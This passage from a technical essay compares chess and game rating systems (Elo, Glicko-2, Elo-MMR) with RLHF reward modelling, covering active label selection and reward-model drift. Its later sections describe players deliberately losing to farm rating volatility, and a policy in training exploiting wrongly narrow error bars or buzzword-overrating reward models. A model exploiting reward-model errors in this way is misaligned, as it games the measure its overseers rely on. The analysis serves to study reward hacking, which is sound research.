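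The best rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws one member at random from an ensemble of ten small networks and takes the response that member scores highest, then draws again until it gets a different response. It needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the quality that random selection reached with 30,000 comparisons. Choosing the pair with the most disagreement worked very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used labels on responses already known to be poor. For example, a label may help determine whether a rambling cover letter deserves a −3 or a −6, but it won't help find the best letter.

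*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* tests a related rule on a 70-million-parameter model with a Bayesian linear head. The rule pairs the best response under one random draw of the weights with a rival chosen for its strength, the uncertainty of the result, or a mixture of both. With 1,400 labels from another reward model, accuracy averaged 56.1% for random pairs and 57.7% to 59.7% for the rule, depending on the mixture. With 3,500 labels, random pairs gave 54.9% and the best version, which ignored uncertainty when choosing the rival, gave 63.5%, but this was a single run. Random pairs did no better with more than twice the labels, which suggests that these figures are unstable.

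*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up from Google DeepMind, returned to picking the pair with the most disagreement. It trained a 9-billion-parameter policy and updated it after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the current policy wrote 16 responses, and 100 small networks estimated the uncertainty. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair chosen for labelling was "positive" and "Neutral.", while the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

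With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. Some of that tenfold reduction in labels came from updating the policy continually, since a version that combined continual updates with random pairs also did much better than ordinary training. Continual updates might also explain why choosing by disagreement no longer fell behind. As the policy improves, it produces fewer poor responses, so choosing by disagreement wastes fewer labels on them.

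Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match what ordinary training achieves with a billion. That projection extends the curve for ordinary training to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they tested.

The simulated labels in the 2024 experiments were realistically noisy. The labeller gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time, similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. But simulated labellers in both studies followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the assumptions about noise built into the reward models were correct. Real people get tired, misread responses and disagree in ways that a single score can't describe.

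The experiments also gave the selection rules different numbers of pairs to choose from. A hundred responses form 4,950 possible pairs, whereas Gleave and Irving's rules chose from 16 existing pairs at a time. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that this small selection may understate the benefit of active learning. The gap between the human and simulated results therefore can't be attributed to the labellers alone.

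### Close pairs or lopsided ones?

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) concentrate labels on pairs whose uncertainty is large relative to the gap between the two responses' scores. They argue that a wide error bar alone isn't enough reason to collect a label. If the gap is probably between 1 and 5, the better response is already clear, but if it is probably between −0.3 and 0.7, the order is still unknown even though the error bar is narrower. They report that their method needs fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

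This makes sense if the goal is to put every pair in the right order, but near-ties take many labels to order. With only direct comparisons, a small gap $g$ takes about $16/g^2$ labels to reach twice its standard error. That is 400 labels for a gap of 0.2 and 6,400 for a gap of 0.05, where choosing the wrong response would hardly matter.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that lopsided pairs were more useful. Thirty language models answered about 60,000 prompts, and each selection rule chose one pair of answers per prompt. A language model judged the answers. The researchers then trained a reward model and a DPO policy on each rule's pairs. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points, on a reward-model benchmark and on the average of four tests of the policy.

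| How the rule chose a pair | Reward model | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain preference | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| One draw's best response and another draw's worst | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| Largest gap that the error bars allow | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| A large Qwen model's answer over a tiny one's, with no labels | 10.0 | 13.7 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 2 points for reward models and 0.8 points for policies as noise. Double Thompson sampling, which won in the 2024 experiments, did worse than random selection. It found good responses but often paired two strong ones, which left little contrast to learn from. Rules that selected pairs with a large gap between the responses did much better. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, they produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs did.

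The last row helps explain why. Its method assumes that the large Qwen model always wins, so it collects no information about preferences, yet it produced the best DPO policy and the worst reward model. DPO seems to benefit from seeing a good response next to a bad one even when the better one is known in advance. The result of the comparison matters more for a reward model. A pair with a large predicted gap can still be informative for a reward model if the gap is also uncertain, like the pair worth 0.25 bits above.

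*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that picked the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest gaps in DPO's implied reward. The rule had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and it made each training cycle about 20 times slower. All the responses came from the policy itself, so they probably differed less in quality than those of 30 different models. The rule also ignored how uncertain the reward estimates were, so the result is weak evidence against choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement.

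Oh and colleagues did find one benefit of the active rule. When they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, some runs with random pairs badly damaged its general abilities. Average benchmark accuracy fell by 10 or 12 points with random pairs, depending on the judge, but hardly changed with the active rule. The stronger models were much less prone to such collapses.

### Pairing chatbots

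A chatbot leaderboard is closer to a game league, because each chatbot can collect thousands of votes. Visitors supply the prompts, but the site can choose which chatbots answer them. Suppose a new chatbot joins 130 others. If the site picks pairs at random, the new chatbot appears in 1.5% of votes, so the site must collect about 65,000 votes for it to receive 1,000. Those 1,000 votes would give its rating a standard error of about 11 Elo points if its opponents were equally strong and had well-established ratings. Against opponents 400 points stronger or weaker, it would need three times as many votes to reach the same standard error.

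One simple rule chooses each pair in proportion to how much another vote would shrink the standard error of its win rate:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n+1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of votes the pair already has. An evenly matched pair with 100 votes is then about 31 times as likely to come up as one with 1,000. This sends votes to newcomers without a separate rule for them. It also spreads a newcomer's votes across many opponents, which avoids Dana and Eli's problem of learning only how two players compare with each other.

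If the main goal is to identify the top chatbot, the site might instead concentrate votes on the leaders. But it would take about 19,000 direct votes to separate two chatbots 5 Elo points apart by two standard errors, and visitors would prefer the better one only 50.7% of the time.

Choosing pairs unevenly can also change the ranking when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, as in the earlier example with three items. A leaderboard can correct for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair. Votes on rarely chosen pairs then count heavily, which makes the scores noisier.

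## What happens when the scored thing changes or exploits the error bar?

Comparisons can go out of date, however carefully a developer chooses them. Players improve, labellers change their standards, and a policy in training starts to write responses unlike any that labellers have compared. Players and policies can also exploit the rule for calculating uncertainty. Some players have learned to inflate their own error bars to their advantage, and policy training favors responses whose error bars are too narrow.

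### Doubt that grows with surprise

Suppose a junior with a well-established rating suddenly starts beating everyone. Glicko shrinks the junior's RD after these wins exactly as it would after ordinary results, so the rating rises slowly. *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) allows for such surges by adding a third number for each player, the volatility $\sigma$, which measures how much the player's true strength typically changes between rating periods. It usually starts at 0.06 on the log-odds scale, or about 10 Elo points.

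After each period, Glicko-2 uses that period's games alone to estimate how far the player's strength is from the old rating. Call this estimate $\Delta$ and its variance $v$. With $\phi$ for the RD on the log-odds scale, $\Delta^2$ should average about $\phi^2 + v + \sigma^2$ if the old numbers were right. A larger $\Delta^2$ raises the volatility and a smaller one lowers it. A constant $\tau$, usually between 0.3 and 1.2, limits the change. The new volatility $\sigma'$ then enters the new RD:

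$$\phi' = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\phi^2 + \sigma'^2} + \dfrac{1}{v}}}$$

For example, someone who plays five even games per period against well-established opponents settles at an RD of about 40. If they win all five, $\Delta^2$ is 4, compared with an expected 0.86. Even with $\tau$ at 1.2, this raises the volatility by only 0.6%. It takes a long run of surprises to change the volatility much, but doubling it raises this player's implied $K$ from about 9 to 17.

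In Glicko-2, an idle player's RD grows with each rating period at a rate set by the player's volatility, which depends on past results. After 12 idle periods, an RD of 50 becomes 62 with a volatility of 0.06 and 88 with a volatility of 0.12.

Detecting a surge this way requires rating games in batches. A win in a single even game also gives a $\Delta^2$ of 4, but $v$ is then 4 as well, so the volatility falls slightly. A player whose rating is updated after every game could win ten even games in a row without ever raising their volatility. The chess site Lichess updates ratings after every game, and the blog post *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* argues for switching to batches so that upsets raise volatility as Glickman intended.

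### What ages in a reward model

A response's text doesn't change, so a reward model has no direct equivalent of a player who improves over the winter. The closest equivalent to a player's idle months is distance from the training data. If a policy switches from writing cover letters to writing comic strips, the old comparisons are still accurate, but they are about cover letters.

The error bar should widen when a player returns after a long absence, and when a response differs from those already compared. A returning grandmaster's old games are evidence of their past skill, which may have changed, so Glicko needs the constant $c$ to describe how quickly players change. A Bayesian linear head needs no such constant because its error bars widen automatically as a response's features move away from those in the comparisons, though this works only if the features capture the difference.

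Labellers' standards can drift over time, as Bai and colleagues suspected had happened with theirs. A developer could borrow Glicko's approach and add a little variance to every weight each month, so that new labels count for more than old ones. The right amount of variance to add is unknown, but asking current labellers to repeat some old comparisons would help measure it.

### Refreshing the reward model

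Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons to keep up with the changing policy. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, they had crowdworkers talk to the latest policies, added the resulting labels to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. Because policy training makes responses less varied, they deployed several versions of the policy at once.

To check that the new labels helped because of what they covered, not just because there were more of them, the researchers trained two policies on equally large data sets. One used about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original model. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of responses selected by an early reward model, and 15,000 from the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The newer comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model got 74% of the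 original kind of comparison right and 67% of the weekly ones, which suggests that good responses are harder to tell apart.

An earlier version of the project lacked such data. Crowdworkers testing for harmful behavior chose the *more* harmful of two responses, so the data contained little about what an excellent answer to a sensitive question looks like. After the policy reached the top of the range of harmlessness scores in the data, it recommended therapy to people who expressed any displeasure.

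New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. Since an imperfect reward model's best fit depends on which responses labellers compared, even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses generally wouldn't produce the best fit for a later policy's. Their method retrains the reward model at intervals and gives each old comparison the weight

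$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ the starting one. Comparisons between responses that the policy now writes more often count for more.

Suppose 1% of the starting policy's job applications were comic strips and the rest were letters, and the current policy writes half of each. Among 100,000 original comparisons, about 10 would be between two comic strips:

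| Pair | Comparisons | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters | 98,010 | 0.26 | 25% |
| Letter and comic strip | 1,980 | 25 | 50% |
| Two comic strips | 10 | 2,500 | 25% |

Ten labels now carry a quarter of the weight, and a standard formula puts the effective size of the whole data set at only about 157 equally weighted comparisons. Reweighting focuses the model on the right responses but leaves little data about them. Ackermann and colleagues mention ways to flatten extreme weights, though these introduce some bias. In their experiments on summaries and chatbot responses, the method did significantly better than standard training.

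There is also a theoretical reason to label responses similar to the policy's own. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound with a separate term for the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's responses. Collecting comparisons of responses closer to the policy's own can reduce that term, but the analysis gives no rule for how many to collect.

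Some recent methods update the reward model throughout policy training. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), one model writes critiques of responses and another scores the critiques. The critiques change during training, so at each iteration the researchers update the scorer on examples with human feedback before using it on the rest.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also improve the policy and reward model together. *The Flip Side of RLHF* uses the reward model's own scores to sort the policy's responses into good and bad examples, leaves out ambiguous ones, and trains on the rest. This keeps the reward model up to date with the policy's outputs but adds no outside evidence. If the reward model confidently overrates buzzwords, the method labels a letter full of them as a good example, and training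 on it can reinforce the mistake.

### Losing on purpose

Players of the mobile game Pokémon GO discovered by accident that they could exploit volatility. The game's ranked league appears to use a form of Glicko-2 and updates ratings after each set of games. A post that Norbe.7630 (2021) copied to a forum for another game, Guild Wars 2, explains the trick:

1. The player loses on purpose until their rating is far below their true skill.
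2. Their opponents are now so weak that they can win or lose at will. They alternate between winning every game in a set and losing every game. The rating stays roughly level, while the extreme results raise the volatility and then the RD.
3. They play normally and climb back. The rating recovers faster than the volatility falls.
4. Back at their true level, they still gain and lose far more points per game than usual, so a lucky streak takes them to a very high peak.

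Under Glicko-2's formulas, a player with a volatility of 0.06 would need about 70 sets of five games to double it if $\tau$ is 1.2, and about 400 if $\tau$ is 0.5. High volatility falls slowly, because an ordinary 3–2 set lowers it only about a quarter as much as a 5–0 set raises it. The game's developer hasn't published its settings, so the real numbers may differ.

The extra points in Pokémon GO come from larger rating swings. A player at their true level still wins about as often as the rating predicts, so on average they gain no more points. But a player who stops playing at a peak keeps the high rating. One remedy is to cap the volatility and rating deviation (RD), as Guild Wars 2 does, according to a reply to Norbe.7630.

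TopCoder, a site for programming contests, also gives larger rating changes to players with inconsistent results. EbTech, one of the developers of a rival system called Elo-MMR, simulated how much a player could gain by exploiting this, applying TopCoder's formula to the record of a leading competitor known as tourist on another contest site, Codeforces. With honest play, tourist's rating was 3284. If tourist had instead played normally for 45 rounds, spent the next 45 deliberately finishing last whenever the rating was above 2975, and then played normally for 15 more, the rating could have reached 3807.

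The simulation covers one exceptional player and assumes that nobody would notice or respond. It shows how large the flaw can be, but a typical player might gain much less.

### A system in which losing never pays

Plain Elo doesn't have this flaw, because if later opponents and results stay the same, a point gained today reduces the gain from the next game by at most $K/695$ of a point, so the player keeps nearly all of it. The flaw arises when surprising results increase the size of later rating changes.

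Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, show that a system can respond faster to inconsistent players without rewarding deliberate losses. After each contest, Elo-MMR converts a player's finishing position into a performance $p_k$, roughly the skill level at which that position would be expected. The player's rating is the value of $s$ that solves

$$\frac{s - p_0}{\beta_0^2} + \sum_k \frac{\pi}{\beta\sqrt{3}} \tanh\!\left(\frac{\pi\,(s - p_k)}{\beta\sqrt{12}}\right) = 0$$

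Here $\pi$ is 3.14, $\beta$ is the noise in a performance, and $p_0$ and $\beta_0$ are the centre and width of the prior. The full system also gives old contests less weight. Every performance pulls the rating toward itself, but tanh levels off, so one extreme result has a limited effect.

Suppose $\beta$ is 200 and we leave out the prior and the fading of old contests. Ana has performed at 1500 in all ten of her contests. Ben has performed at 1100 in five and 1900 in five, so both are rated 1500. If each then performs at 1900, Ana gains 21 points and Ben gains 144. Ben's rating moves more because his past performances are so far from it that their pulls on it hardly change as it moves. But if Ben lost those five contests on purpose, he gained nothing by it, because his rating is now 1644 and would have been 1900 if he had performed at 1900 every time.

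Ebtekar and Liu prove this in general. If the contests each player entered and the other players' ratings and relative rankings stay the same, finishing higher in any past contest can only raise a player's current rating. A better finish raises the player's performance estimate for that contest and therefore the rating after it, and a higher rating can only raise the performance estimates in later contests. The proof also relies on the fact that the rule for fading old contests doesn't depend on how well the player did in them.

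The guarantee didn't reduce accuracy in the paper's tests. Elo-MMR correctly predicted 78.6% of pairings on Codeforces, compared with 78.3% for the site's own system, and 73.1% on TopCoder, compared with 72.3% for TopCoder's. It was also six times as fast as the Codeforces system on that site's data.

The tested version stored up to 500 past performances per player, while Glicko-2 stores three numbers. A simpler version stores only a rating and an uncertainty and keeps the guarantee, but it no longer distinguishes consistent players like Ana from erratic ones like Ben. The method also assumes contests with many entrants, because it treats each performance as precisely known. Comparing each player only with the opponents closest in rating saves time, but it breaks the exact guarantee because different players then face different comparison groups.

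### Protecting a rating

The theorem takes the contests a player enters as given, so it doesn't cover players who avoid contests. Herbrich and colleagues saw players on Xbox Live protect or boost their ratings by stopping play, choosing opponents carefully or cheating. Lichess had "peaksitters", who reached a high rating and stopped playing. The site lowered the maximum RD allowed on its leaderboards in response. Since RD grows while a player is idle, peaksitters now drop off quickly.

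Choosing opponents is harder to prevent. *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (Bodwin and Zhang, 2022) shows that under Elo a player's expected rating change is largest against an opponent halfway between the player's current rating and true strength. With a $K$ of 20, a player rated 1500 whose true strength is 1700 gains an average of 5.6 points per game against opponents rated 1600, but only 2.0 against opponents rated 2000. A player rated 1700 whose true strength is 1500 loses those same amounts. Players can therefore raise their expected ratings by seeking close games when underrated and lopsided ones when overrated.

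They also prove that a simple rating system can't remove this incentive completely. They consider systems that keep one number per player, use only the latest game, and give the winner exactly what the loser loses. If the expected rating change never depended on the opponent's rating, there could be at most three levels of skill at which each level beats the one below 75% of the time, and chess has far more than three.

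A weaker version can hold, in which the choice of opponent doesn't matter as long as the players are reasonably well matched. It requires a constant $K$ and, if forecasts depend only on the rating gap, a win probability that rises linearly with the gap. The chess statistician Jeff Sonas found that a straight line fits games between players rated above 2200 as well as the logistic curve does, but the logistic curve fits better when weaker players are included.

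### How policy training finds bad error bars

A policy in ordinary training can't farm volatility. The reward model is usually fixed while the policy learns from it, so the policy's responses don't change the error bars. Even if the developer later retrains the reward model on those responses, ordinary training rewards each response for its current score, so a bad response isn't rewarded for making later scores rise faster.

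Both cases put strong pressure on a number that includes an uncertainty estimate. A response can score highly because its error bar is wrongly narrow, and a few such mistakes are enough to exploit.

In the earlier example with 10,000 cover letters, the discount usually kept the 100 strings of buzzwords from the top, but only because their error bars were right. If just 10 of the 100 wrongly get the narrow error bar of an ordinary letter, one of those 10 has the highest discounted score about a third of the time. Those 10 are only 0.1% of the candidates, so they would barely change the result of a test of average calibration.

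Further play also corrects an inflated game rating, but further policy training doesn't correct an inflated reward score. A Pokémon GO player who keeps playing after a lucky peak will lose games and drop back. An overrated response keeps its score however often the policy writes it, unless someone collects new labels. Bai and colleagues could detect some of this inflation without new labels. They trained two reward models on separate halves of the data and used only one to train the policy. The two gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. But this check misses errors that both models share.

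A reward model shouldn't have a guarantee exactly like Elo-MMR's. If each response had its own score, as players do, it would be reasonable to require that winning another comparison never lower that score. But when responses share features, a win sometimes should lower the winner's score. Suppose labellers prefer a vaccine explanation with one joke to the same explanation with two. The model should learn that jokes are bad, which lowers the winner's score relative to an explanation with none.

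A more useful guarantee would be that a high score, after any discount, means high quality even for responses that training has searched for. None of the methods discussed here provides it. Ackermann and colleagues come closest to accounting for changes in the policy. They prove that, as comparisons accumulate, their reweighted reward model approaches the best available fit for the current policy's responses. But the bound is proportional to the largest weight. In the comic-strip example, with 100,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, one of the bound's two terms alone is 21 times the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing.

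Elo-MMR's theorem follows from the update rule, so it holds even if the model of performance is wrong. The bound for reward models depends on having enough relevant data, and it covers only average error on the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues note that training won't necessarily reach the best policy even with an accurate reward model at each stage.
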